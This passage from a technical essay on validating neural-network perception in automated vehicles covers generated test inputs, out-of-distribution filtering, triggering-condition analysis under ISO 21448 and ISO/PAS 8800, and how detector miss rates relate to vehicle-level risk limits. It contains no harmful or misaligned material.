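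The share of tests judged invalid depends on the model used to judge them, as Dola and colleagues found when they replaced the autoencoder with another generative model. The autoencoder had rejected between 36% and 46% of one tool's digit images for three networks and under 1% for the fourth. The second model rejected all of the images for all four networks. Brightening the digits produced up to 94% "invalid" tests for one network and under 1% for two others. However, a car's camera also records much brighter images when the car leaves a tunnel into sunlight, and those are valid inputs.

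Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared filters of this kind with human judgment. They called an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels, such as "5" for a picture of a digit. Two automated validators and 220 people recruited online judged images that five generators had produced for three tasks, with two people judging each image. When the two people agreed, the validators matched their judgment 78% of the time.

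The validators and people disagreed in both directions. On handwritten digits altered by DeepXplore, each validator accepted 35% of the images and people accepted 81%. The tool had lightened parts of the black background, which never happens in the original data but leaves the digit readable. On house numbers redrawn by another tool in black and white, the validators accepted at most 1% and people accepted 61%. Conversely, the validators accepted all 20 of one generator's photographs of pizza. The two human assessors agreed on ten of these and rejected four of the ten as not showing any real object, because they combined familiar textures into something meaningless.

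For a driving system, wrongly rejecting valid images is a more serious error than accepting invalid ones, which mostly wastes the engineers' time. Wrong rejections remove the failures on scenes that a person can understand but the training data lack, and these could easily include the reflective strips.

*Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) argues that generative models capture the features of images but easily lose changes to individual pixels. A search for tests inside such a model may therefore vary only the features and miss failures caused by noise-like pixel changes.

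### What people accept as a valid test

Newer generators can alter a whole scene in realistic detail, which makes human judgement more important. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) included diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. They relied on the judgement of 364 people instead of distribution-based validators, because such validators only check for similarity to the training data and do not check whether the correct answer has changed.

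The results varied greatly with the subject of the images. With the larger of two step sizes, the diffusion model made an image classifier fail on 73 pictures of pizza. People accepted all 73 as valid and still saw a pizza in 63. For handwritten digits, the same kind of model produced 87 failures, of which people accepted 35 as digits but only 12 as the intended digit. In the other 23 accepted images, the generator had turned one digit into another, so the network may have been right. Similarly, if a generator removes a pedestrian from a road scene while adding fog, a detector that reports no pedestrian is correct.

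One can make generated images more acceptable, but at a price. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied a common control called truncation. The generator builds each image from a list of numbers *w*, and truncation pulls that list towards the average list *w̄*:

*w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)*

Truncation pulls every image towards the average. At ψ = 1 it has no effect, and smaller values give more typical images. For handwritten digits, people accepted 11 of 25 test images without truncation and 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6, while a measure of variety among the accepted images fell from 0.194 to 0.152. The best setting is uncertain, because the samples are small and acceptance dropped back to 17 at ψ = 0.5. The loss of variety matters for safety work because truncation tends to remove the unusual cases testers hope to find, such as a pedestrian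 with an atypical appearance.

Driving studies have to define validity in terms of the road. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) used diffusion models to change the weather, season and place in a simulator's camera images. A separate network marked the road in each original and altered image, and the program discarded pairs whose road shapes differed too much. Depending on the method, between 52% and 99% of the images were valid. The best method altered only the surroundings of the road. In 108 simulations, four lane-keeping systems failed 600 times, 20 times as often as under the simulator's own conditions.

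Baresi and colleagues describe their 52 added conditions as "OOD conditions" (out-of-distribution) in one place, and elsewhere write of extending the simulator's range of ODD (operational design domain) conditions. The two terms mean different things. A failure in synthetic autumn is out-of-distribution if the training images came from summer, and it is inside the ODD only if somebody specified the system for autumn. The images also test only how a condition looks. Baresi and colleagues did not model changes in grip, so staying in lane when snow is added to the images does not show that a car can steer on real snow.

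*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2025 survey, reports that diffusion models sometimes ignored details of pedestrians requested in the prompt, including the colour of their clothes. A tester who asks for reflective strips should therefore check that the image shows them. The survey also mentions generated scenarios in which the car was not at fault for the collision. Such collisions are possible, but they are poor evidence of a functional insufficiency.

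A realism check on a whole scenario has to cover movement as well as appearance. In a study described in *From Particles to Perils* (2026), 30 experienced drivers watched 12 videos of simulated safety violations. They rated the paths of the surrounding vehicles on a five-point scale from "very unrealistic" to "very realistic" and explained any rating below neutral. This is a sensible check on whether other cars behave plausibly, but it does not test whether the simulated images resemble those from a real camera.

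Whether people can recognise what an image shows is an imperfect test of whether it could occur. Riccio and Tonella note that a digitally altered dog can be recognisable as an animal and still look extremely unrealistic. The opposite case, a realistic image in which people cannot recognise the object, matters more on the road. In thick fog or against a low sun, a pedestrian can be invisible in the image to both people and the network. A human assessor would reasonably reject that image as a test of the detector, since nobody could label it correctly from the pixels. But the car will meet such conditions if its ODD includes them, so the situation is still a fair test of the vehicle, which may have radar or may need to slow down.

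### Testing against the requirement

A further option is to judge a test image by the specification. Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SeFaR*, start from a requirement with a precondition and a required response. One of their examples, based on the Virginia driving code, is that a car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. An altered image is a fair test as long as the precondition still holds, however rare such an image is in the training data. The method works as follows:

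1. The tester lists features that should not affect the response, such as the colour and type of the vehicle ahead.
2. An image-editing model changes one feature at a time. Starting from 100 images that the network handles correctly, it makes ten versions of each.
3. The program runs the network on the 1,000 results and keeps those that violate the requirement.
4. A second model compares each failing image with its original and describes the differences in words. The program groups similar descriptions to find the most common ones.
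5. The program repeats the process for narrower features, for instance particular colours.

Changing the vehicle ahead to blue, green or teal consistently produced failures. The program found teal through the comparison, although nobody had listed it. Among vehicle types, trucks appeared in the most failing images. These results are more useful to a safety engineer than a measure of distance from the training data, because "a teal vehicle close ahead" is a condition the team can look for on the road and test again.

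The method relies on the testers to recognise which features are irrelevant. If a rule forbids passing a stopped school bus, changing the bus into a saloon car removes the rule's precondition. The image editor can also invalidate the precondition by accident, as examples from Mozumder and colleagues show. Their driving network came from a simulator and reacted to single images, so a wrong command to accelerate is at most a potential cause of hazardous behaviour.

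### The argument for discarding out-of-distribution failures

A car's developer makes a commitment about the vehicle throughout its operational design domain (ODD), which can include conditions outside the distribution the network learned from. The network offers no statistical guarantee in those conditions, and Berend and colleagues call this a fundamental assumption of deep learning. The case for discarding failures found there starts from this assumption and is partly right. But when the conditions are within the ODD, the lack of a guarantee gives the team more reason to examine the failures.

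Berend's argument also depends on the assumption that the training distribution is "aligned with the task", so that an error outside it is "not relevant". For a benchmark this is nearly true by definition, since a digit classifier's task is to classify digits like those in the dataset. The assumption fails in driving, where people set the task by specifying a function and an ODD, and the training data are a sample that may leave out part of it. A road worker at night is relevant to the task of a car that drives in cities at night, even if the training data contain no images of one.

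Discarding out-of-distribution failures also requires a reliable way to identify them. Berend concedes that there is "no perfect ground truth" for this. A threshold at the 99th percentile necessarily misclassifies 1% of the training examples as out-of-distribution, and the large differences between Dola and colleagues' two models show that the results depend heavily on the choice of model. These detectors can be useful in a vehicle, where a doubtful input can prompt caution, but a false alarm during testing can lead testers to discard evidence of an in-distribution failure.

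Dola and colleagues warn that developers may stop using test generators if they have to sort through masses of meaningless images. They also found that invalid tests can raise coverage scores, which are meant to measure how thoroughly tests exercise a network, above what valid tests achieve. Berend reports that a network retrained only with out-of-distribution errors lost 54.62% accuracy on average on a test set of generated errors. These are good reasons to sort the images, look at the plausible ones first and keep the rest out of the training set. But they don't show that the failures are harmless, because an image that is a bad training example can still reveal that the car has trouble with a certain kind of clothing.

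The argument therefore works only when the out-of-distribution input could not occur. A team that wants to drop a failure should establish this directly, for example by showing that the camera cannot produce the pattern. If the situation could occur but lies outside the ODD, the team still has to consider how the car might end up in it. Resemblance to the training data is also not a reason to keep a failure. For the invented car, the distribution filter would keep a missed lorry on a motorway and might discard the road worker.

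### Does a network have its own operating domain?

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid accept that engineers need a written domain but doubt that it describes what a network can handle. People describe roads, signs and weather, but a network processes arrays of numbers, so they argue that its "actual" operating domain differs from the written one and that relying too heavily on the written one leads to false confidence. They propose probing the trained network for gaps, comparing the results with the human description, and using them for safety analysis and monitoring. Engineers would train the network further only if a gap posed a severe enough risk and they had no better way to deal with it.

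The object detector YOLO v5 labelled a piece of street art on a building as a bus. In the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, an automated test vehicle kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost track of her path. In both cases, software failed on something that people recognise. Because these two examples were chosen for their failures, they cannot show how common such failures are or whether they follow a pattern that can be described.

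*SeFaR* comes closer to testing whether people's idea of what matters is a good guide to the network, although Mozumder and colleagues did not design it as a test. If it were a good guide, changes that people consider irrelevant would rarely alter the network's response. For the requirement about a vehicle 10 metres ahead, the network failed on none of the 1,000 images with a changed background, but it did fail when only the colour of the vehicle ahead changed. People's judgement was therefore a good guide for background but not for colour. Even the background result did not hold for some of the other driving requirements, where background changes did cause failures.

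This supports Ryan and McDermid's main claim and their warning against assuming that the conditions people find difficult, such as fog and rain, must be the difficult ones for a network. Drawing the boundary of the actual domain is the harder part of their proposal. A list of colours that cause trouble is useful, but a network that lacks robustness can fail on one image and succeed on a nearly identical one, and no description of the weather and roads will separate the two. Ryan and McDermid recognise that translating a network's internal model into real-world terms is a problem, and say they are unsure how feasible their approach is.

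Under ISO 21448, the developer specifies the ODD, so a network cannot have an actual ODD that differs from the specified one. Ryan and McDermid want to map the conditions in which the network performs well enough. Engineers should keep that map alongside the ODD and never replace the ODD with it, because comparing the two shows the conditions in which the car is supposed to drive but may not be able to. Each of those conditions is a potential triggering condition, even if the training data contain nothing like it.

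## Deciding whether a test failure poses an unacceptable risk

A failing image that could occur inside the operational design domain is a reason to suspect an unacceptable risk. To decide whether the risk is unacceptable, the team has to reproduce the failure, find the condition that causes it, determine how the whole vehicle responds and compare the resulting risk with a limit. Many cases end before the team has completed all these steps. For example, the team doesn't need a track test if a detector appeared to fail only because the image was labelled wrongly.

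ISO spreads this work over several clauses of ISO 21448:2022, and in the August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 ISO adds clauses for AI systems. Their titles suggest roughly this match:

| Question | ISO 21448:2022 | ISO/PAS 8800 (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Which condition causes the failure? | 7.3, analysis of potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions | 13.4.2, safety analysis based on test results |
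| Does the error matter to the vehicle? | 7.4, acceptability of the system's response | 6.7.3, classification of errors by safety impact |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | 10.7, residual risk from known hazardous scenarios | Outside its scope |

Engineers have the least agreed-upon guidance on the first question. In a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, Wan (2025) concludes that no mature method exists for systematically identifying triggering conditions.

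### Reproducing the failure

The team should first rerun the input through the same version of the network and check that the label is correct. Wrong labels are common enough to matter. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023), experts reviewed 62 unusual scenes from a lidar detector's test data and noted labelling errors eight times.

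The team then needs new examples of the suspected condition, because rerunning one image shows only that the software gives repeatable results. If the detector missed a pedestrian under synthetic low sun, engineers can put a dummy on a wet test track when the sun is low and see whether the real camera and detector miss it too.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW did this kind of work for its first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. BMW schedules track tests for when it expects the weather it needs, and records the raw sensor data along with the true positions of objects. Engineers can then replay the recordings through each new software version without repeating the drive.

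A few successful runs do not show that the risk from a triggering condition is acceptable. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 100 has an 82% chance of completing 20 independent runs without a miss.

### Varying the condition

The simplest experiment compares runs with and without the triggering condition. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023), Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues describe such an experiment for a mobile robot that uses four lidars to brake for obstacles. The baseline is a dry road in clear weather with a stationary object at the end. They add one condition at a time and ask whether it affects the sensing, the algorithm that interprets the data, the decision or the brakes.

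Experts expect heavy snow to shorten the lidars' range, so that the robot detects the object too late. They also think heavy fog could produce false objects and needless emergency braking, and heavy rain could lengthen the braking distance. Tests then have to confirm these judgements against the baseline, for instance by measuring the time left before a collision.

To run such a test in a simulator, engineers have to define the conditions numerically. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite*, Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues (2023) define heavy snow as visibility of at most 500 metres, illuminance between 1 and 2,000 lux and a factor of 0.8 applied to road friction. For heavy snow at night, the stricter limit of less than 1 lux replaces the daytime illuminance range.

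The tool runs the function with these settings and compares the results with the baseline. The comparison is meant to show whether a potential triggering condition is an actual one, and at what value it starts to matter. That threshold is useful because engineers can retest a condition such as "visibility below 200 metres" (an illustrative figure), but not one as vague as "bad snow". The paper describes the procedure but reports no results from it.

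Adding one condition at a time makes the cause easier to see, but it can miss conditions that do harm only together. Werling and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated data. They examine whether the distance at which a sensor detects a car partly blocking the lane depends on rain, the approaching car's speed, or the blocking car's sideways offset or angle.

One experiment starts with all four factors at their low values and raises one at a time. It repeats each setting 20 times, for a total of 100 runs, and shows that offset and speed matter. The other tests all 16 combinations of high and low values six times each, for a total of 96 runs. It shows that the angle matters as well and that the angle's effect depends on speed. Its estimates are also about a third more precise.

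Werling and colleagues generated the data from a formula, so the right answer is known:

*y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + noise*

Here *y* is the simulated response, and *x₁* (offset), *x₂* (angle) and *x₃* (speed) each equal −1 when low and +1 when high. At low speed the last term becomes +2*x₂* and cancels the −2*x₂*, so the angle has no effect. At high speed the two terms add up to −4*x₂*. The first experiment changed the angle only at low speed, so repeating it would never have revealed the problem.

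Suppose a detector works in low sun on dry roads and under cloud on wet roads, but fails when a wet road reflects low sun into the camera. A team that varies one factor at a time from a dry, cloudy baseline would find no failure. Testing all four combinations of light and road surface would expose the failure and show that the triggering condition is low sun combined with a wet road.

The number of combinations doubles with each added factor, so ten factors give 1,024. Werling and colleagues reduce the work by assuming that a few factors and simple interactions account for most of the effect. This assumption is a reasonable starting point for a sensor but less safe for a neural network whose output changes between nearly identical images, so a team should check how well the fitted model predicts new runs.

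### Searching recordings for a cause

Adee and colleagues propose a method for when a team has many failures but no suspected cause. They test it on a neural network that detects vehicles from lidar data, recorded mostly on European motorways. The method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect given its causes.

1. Experts draw the diagram. In this case they expected the detector to miss objects because of occlusion (something hides part of the object), truncation (part of the object lies outside the view) or reflections, which in turn depend on the weather.
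2. A program fills in the probabilities from 80% of the data.
3. For each object in the other 20%, the program works out how probable the outcome was according to the tables. The p-value is the share of training examples that were at least as improbable.
4. The program flags a scene if more than 5% of its objects have p-values below 5%. (The actual calculation also handles ties.)
5. Experts study the flagged scenes, about 3.7% of the test scenes on average, and suggest conditions missing from the diagram.
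6. They add a condition, relearn the tables and count the flagged scenes again. A fall in the count suggests that the new diagram explains the data better.

The experts found a possible new condition in 33 of the 62 scenes flagged for missed objects and put the other 29 down to chance. Adee and colleagues then tested several changes:

| Change to the diagram | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
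|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Motorway or city driving affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Whether a vehicle is parked, stopped or moving affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Truncation no longer affects misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The effect of city driving remained undecided because the data contained only 863 points from cities, compared with 199,645 from motorways. A team could easily mistake an undecided result like this for evidence that the condition is harmless.

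The finding on traffic density is worth investigating, but the method detects association and cannot prove a cause. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a variable missing from the diagram could explain the apparent effect. A controlled experiment could test whether traffic density itself has an effect by changing the number of cars around each car while keeping the visible part of that car the same.

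Adee and colleagues call traffic density a triggering condition, but they examined only missed objects, so in ISO 21448's terms it is still a potential triggering condition.

### From a wrong output to the vehicle's behaviour

Testers can run a network on recorded images and compare its outputs with the right answers, or they can let it drive in a simulator, where every output changes what the camera sees next. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compares the two methods on three public networks that steer a car directly from camera images.

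Researchers generated 90 scenarios with different roads, weather and traffic, and tested three neural networks both on recorded images and in a driving test. On the images, a network failed if its average steering error was 2.5° or more. In the driving test, it failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane. The two verdicts differed in 46%, 63% and 60% of the scenarios for the three networks.

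In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed on images and failed when driving. In one scenario its error stayed below 1° on every image, but the errors added up until the car was more than 1.5 metres off centre. The two exceptions were close to the limits, and Ul Haq and colleagues found that the car had passed the driving test only because the road was too short for it to drift further.

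Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as straight roads, in which an image test, which takes less computation, could replace the simulator. None of the rules they extracted predicted agreement between the two tests more than 71% of the time. The percentages depend on the limits set for the two tests, although they report that a stricter limit for images did not change their conclusion. The networks they tested are old, but errors can build up in any system whose outputs affect its next inputs.

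A good score on recorded images is weak evidence that a car will drive safely. The study cannot show how often a bad score is harmless, because each network steered with nothing to correct its errors. To find out whether a pedestrian detector's error is harmless when tracking or radar backs it up, the team has to run the whole system, including everything that could compensate for the error.

Distance also affects whether an error matters. The robot that Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues studied brakes once an obstacle is closer than

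*d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b*

where *v* is its speed, *ρ* its response time, *a* the most it could accelerate before responding and *b* the least it can be relied on to brake. With their values (50 km/h, 1 second, 2 m/s² and 5 m/s²), the distance is about 40 metres. If snow cuts the lidars' range to 60 metres, the robot can still stop. At 30 metres, it may not. If a slippery road also reduces *b* to 4 m/s², the robot needs about 46 metres. (The two ranges and the reduced braking are illustrative.)

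The snow impairs the sensor in both cases, but only the shorter range is a potential cause of a collision. A pass mark for the sensor alone would hide this difference. Werling and colleagues avoid such a mark for this reason and because a late detection may still let the car slow enough to make the collision much less severe. Instead, they record the detection distance and feed it into a simulation of the vehicle.

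These vehicle tests give a team a sound basis for classifying a network's errors by safety impact, which clause 6.7.3 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers. A brief missed detection that the tracker fills in belongs in a different class from one that delays braking, even if the two look the same in the detector's output.

### Judging the vehicle's response

Once the team knows how the vehicle responds, it has to decide whether the response is acceptable. This is the subject of clause 7.4 in the 2022 edition of ISO 21448. The withdrawn 2019 specification has a corresponding clause, in which ISO (2019) accepts the response without further improvement of the function if it meets two conditions:

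- The probability that the system causes a hazardous event is below the target.
- No scenario is systematically unacceptable for a particular vehicle.

Under the second condition, a developer cannot use a low average risk to justify a failure that always occurs in a particular situation. ISO's example is a structure that always makes the emergency braking system brake too hard. Few cars in the fleet may pass it, so the average risk is tiny, but someone who lives nearby could face the danger every day.

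Under the 2019 text of ISO 21448, a developer can judge the risk acceptable before working out probabilities if the behaviour causes no harm or if the people involved can generally control the event. Otherwise the analysis continues.

A low rating under ISO 26262 does not justify ending the risk assessment. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The hazard is that the function switches on when it should not, for instance because the perception system wrongly classifies the car as within the operational design domain.

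Their ISO 26262 analysis rated this hazard QM, which calls only for ordinary quality management, because the driver remains responsible. Their SOTIF analysis found that severe injuries were possible and that drivers could usually, but not always, prevent them. The team therefore still had to assess the residual risk. Dismissing a network's failure because its component is rated QM would skip that assessment.

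### Setting the acceptance criterion

An acceptance criterion specifies what counts as the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. It can be a number, such as a maximum rate of hazardous events, or a qualitative rule. Developers should set it before they see the test results, because they may otherwise be tempted to choose a limit that the system already meets.

Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles that developers can use to justify a criterion:

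- GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", compares the new system with existing ones.
- A positive risk balance requires the system to reduce risk overall, usually compared with human drivers.
- ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", weighs further reductions in risk against their cost.
- Minimum endogenous mortality compares the added risk with the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die.

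Only some of these lead directly to a number. For a positive risk balance, Werling and colleagues use invented figures of 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of manual driving, a combined rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The system has to stay below that rate by a chosen safety factor. With an illustrative factor of three, the limit would be 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

An overall comparison of risk can hide who bears it. In the 2019 text, ISO accepts under GAMAB that the risk from one hazard may rise if reductions elsewhere offset it. A car could therefore meet the criterion by protecting its occupants better while hitting more pedestrians, who never chose to use the system. A separate limit on harm to pedestrians would prevent this, and seems necessary for a detector whose main purpose is to detect them.

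### From the vehicle to one network

A limit on injuries per hour says little to the people who train a detector. They need to know how often it may miss a pedestrian. Werling and colleagues start the conversion with a formula for brief situations that require the car to react:

*injury rate = scenario rate × P(hazardous behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)*

Each probability assumes that the events before it have happened. In their example, a stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane once in every 50 hours of driving. If the car does not react, it will certainly collide, and one collision in ten is fatal. The developer allows this scenario a budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. Dividing the budget by 0.02 × 1 × 0.1 gives the highest acceptable probability of not reacting, 5 × 10⁻⁷, or once in two million encounters. (Werling and colleagues chose these figures to explain the method, and they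 are not BMW's own.)

Nobody can stage two million encounters on a test track. Werling and colleagues propose instead that camera, lidar and radar each watch for the obstacle separately and that the car brakes if at least two of them detect it. If *p₁*, *p₂* and *p₃* are the sensors' probabilities of missing it, and the misses are independent, the system fails with probability

*p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃*

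They estimate each probability as (misses + 1) / (trials + 2), so that a sensor with no misses does not count as perfect. If the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 trials, the formula gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Engineers would need around 100,000 failure-free trials of the whole car to support the same estimate.

This is still 22 times the limit for the blocked lane. By the same formulas, about 2,450 trials without a miss by any sensor would be enough, which is feasible. But this smaller number is enough only if the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar can both have difficulty telling a stationary object from its background. If that made both sensors miss the object in one encounter in 100,000 (an illustrative figure), the system would exceed the limit twentyfold, however rarely each sensor failed otherwise.

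### An objection to ISO/PAS 8800

Werling and colleagues argue that the standards leave this conversion to the developer. For level 3 and above, they write, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the vehicle's criterion down into performance that engineers can verify in a component, but "stays vague" on how to do it. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already done this and assigned error rates or similar targets to the AI component.

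The 2024 draft supports the second point at least in part, because ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards. The draft's clause 9.5.4, on restricting how often output insufficiencies occur, can help a team that knows how much risk the component is allowed to contribute. A detector team without that information may choose a figure that its network can reach.

A document about AI components can reasonably leave out the vehicle analysis, because the same detector can need very different error rates in different cars. The objection is therefore stronger against ISO 21448, which is meant to connect component and vehicle requirements. It also applies mainly to higher levels of automation. Werling and colleagues accept that at level 2, where the driver can correct most errors, developers can often test the whole vehicle against its limit. Their example is a limit of one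 lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours, which ordinary road tests can check.

BMW's engineers have an interest in presenting their framework as the method that was missing. But they used it in developing a real level 3 car and getting it approved, so the conversion is possible in practice, at least for a system confined to slow motorway traffic. City streets with pedestrians would require many more scenarios and much more data.

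### Worked example: low sun on a wet road

The figures in this example are illustrative. A team has shown by experiment that its detector sometimes misses pedestrians when the sun is low and the road is wet. The car spends 0.5% of its driving time in this condition. During that time, it has 0.2 pedestrian conflicts per hour, meaning encounters in which it must brake or steer to avoid someone. The detector misses the pedestrian in 1 of 1,000 conflicts, and the car's other safeguards, such as radar, fail in 1 of 100 misses.

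The rate of hazardous events is the product of these figures:

*0.005 × 0.2 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸ per hour*

The risk is one event in 100 million hours of driving (10⁻⁸ per hour), ten times the 10⁻⁹ per hour that the acceptance criterion allows. To meet the criterion without other changes, the detector could miss at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000.

The team then discovers that glare also affects the safeguards. For example, the backup may include a second camera, or the braking logic may wait for a camera to confirm a radar detection. The safeguards now fail in 1 of 10 cases in which the detector misses the pedestrian.

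| | Safeguards fail in 1 of 100 misses | Safeguards fail in 1 of 10 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts in this condition, per hour of all driving | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Missed pedestrians per hour | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Hazardous events per hour | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Compared with the criterion | 10 times too high | 100 times too high |
| Highest acceptable miss rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The risk is now ten times higher, although the detector is no worse than before. The first figure for the safeguards may still have been correct as an average. Suppose that glare is severe in 5% of the conflicts, and that the safeguards fail in 10% of those conflicts and in 0.5% of the rest. Over all conflicts, they fail in just under 1%. But if nearly all the detector's misses happen in severe glare, the safeguards fail in nearly 10% of the cases in which the car needs them. The team should therefore measure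 how often the safeguards fail when the detector has missed someone, instead of using their average failure rate over all conflicts.

The detector's miss rate must be per encounter, not per frame. It also cannot be estimated from a test generator's results, because the generator searches for failures. Werling and colleagues instead draw the details of each track test at random from a distribution fitted to data from customers' cars.

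The estimate also depends on the sample size. If the team's figure of 1 in 1,000 comes from a single miss in 1,000 encounters, the estimate that Werling and colleagues recommend is 2 in 1,002, which doubles the calculated risk. The team would need about 10,000 encounters without a miss to show a rate of 1 in 10,000 by the same method, and about ten times as many to show a rate of 1 in 100,000.

The limit for low sun may be stricter than the criterion itself. If 10⁻⁹ is the limit for all missed pedestrians, low sun can account for only part of it, because darkness, rain and unusual clothing also contribute. Scenarios that nobody has found yet contribute too, and a team cannot fill in the factors of this calculation for them.

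The 0.5% is also an average over the fleet. A commuter who drives towards the rising sun in a rainy region might spend 5% of their driving time in the condition and so face ten times the average risk. Even if the fleet as a whole met the criterion, the team would have to ask whether the risk on that commuter's route was acceptable.

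## Unknown hazardous scenarios and what testing reveals about them

The team could calculate the risk from low sun on a wet road because it had already found that condition. Cars also encounter conditions that no engineer has thought of, and ISO 21448 requires developers to evaluate the risk from those too. Test generators can find some of these conditions, but their results do not show how many are left or how often cars will encounter them, so developers need other methods to estimate the remaining risk.

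### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Madala and Do (2021), in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, reproduce the scheme from the 2019 specification:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| **Unknown** | Area 3 | Area 4 |

The aim is to enlarge area 1 (known scenarios that are not hazardous) and shrink areas 2 (known hazardous scenarios) and 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios). Finding a hazardous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2 but doesn't make any car safer. The scenario moves to area 1 only once the developers have dealt with the danger, so a productive search makes area 2 larger at first.

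Counting scenarios is a poor way to measure the areas, because varying a pedestrian's walking speed can turn one scenario into a thousand. A better measure is how often cars encounter the scenarios in each area and how much harm results. A team could remove a thousand scenarios from area 3 and barely reduce the risk if cars almost never encounter them.

Clause 10 of the 2022 edition covers known scenarios and clause 11 covers unknown ones. According to Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, developers must show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios also meets the acceptance criteria. The recommended methods include exploring scenarios on real roads and running long-term fleet tests. Nobody can list every unknown, so Madala and Do read the standards as mainly requiring evidence that unknowns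 are rare and a way to learn from those that occur.

### Unknown to whom?

Madala and Do point out that a scenario can be unknown to the engineers, to the vehicle or to one machine learning model inside it. They also separate "unknown knowns", where the knowledge exists but goes unused, from "unknown unknowns", where it is missing. Most of their examples concern pedestrians:

| | The knowledge exists but goes unused | The knowledge is missing |
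|---|---|---|
| **Engineers** | They know that people differ in race but assume that the detector copes with everyone | They have never considered a pedestrian in a reflective costume |
| **Vehicle** | Its lidar detects a pedestrian, but the software gives priority to cameras that do not | It meets snow in a region where nobody prepared it for snow |
| **Model** | It detects a pedestrian in one frame and misses the same person in the next | Its training data contain nobody in a certain kind of clothing |

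Area 3 contains hazardous scenarios that engineers have not identified. Whether a scenario counts as unknown therefore depends on what engineers know, not on what the network was trained on. If engineers know that the training data lack snow, snow is a known problem, however unfamiliar it is to the network. A network may also generalise well enough to detect a pedestrian in a costume that no engineer imagined. That scenario belongs in area 4, which contains unknown scenarios that are not hazardous. Because "out-of-distribution" does not mean "unknown", a team that finds failures on inputs unfamiliar to the network has not necessarily discovered a new danger.

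Madala and Do recommend analysing the unknowns of all three. The analysis helps in choosing a repair, since the ignored lidar requires a change in how the car combines its sensors, while the missing clothing requires more data. It does not change which area the scenario is in.

A scenario can be known to some engineers and unknown to others. The tests by Kidd and Spivey made reflective strips a known problem for anyone who read about them, but for a developer who did not, the scenario may still be in area 3. It is reasonable to count a failure as identified only when the people responsible for the vehicle's safety have heard of it, so a failure recorded only in a log file that nobody has opened would not count.

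### When a test failure makes a scenario known

A failing image moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2 if three things are true:

- Engineers can describe a recurring scenario behind the image, including the condition that causes the failure.
- The whole vehicle behaves hazardously in that scenario.
- The scenario was not already on the team's list.

Unless the team describes the scenario in which a failure occurred, it knows only about one image. If the detector fails but the radar stops the car in time, the team has moved a scenario from area 4 (unknown, not hazardous) to area 1 (known, not hazardous), which is worth recording but removes no hazard. If low sun was already listed as a triggering condition, another hundred failures in low sun add evidence about area 2 (known, hazardous).

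The description of a triggering condition also determines which scenarios become known. If the team writes down "reflective strips on black clothing at night" after a single failure, a scenario where the strips cause the same failure on a cyclist at dusk is still unknown, even though the underlying weakness is the same.

### Simulated violations labelled as unknown hazards

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander use a much simpler rule in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*. Their framework classifies a scenario as area 3 if any simulated run violates a safety constraint, and as "Known Safe" if none does.

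Hodge and colleagues tested a robot that has to visit numbered tiles around a circular arena, in order, without hitting obstacles. One language model designed the layouts and another criticised them. The researchers ran 512 of these layouts 50 times each and did the same with two sets of random layouts. The robot completed about 80% of the runs on random layouts and a smaller share on those from the language models. In one of the hardest of these, with a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, it had 89 collisions in 50 runs, ran out of time in 15 and visited a wrong tile in seven.

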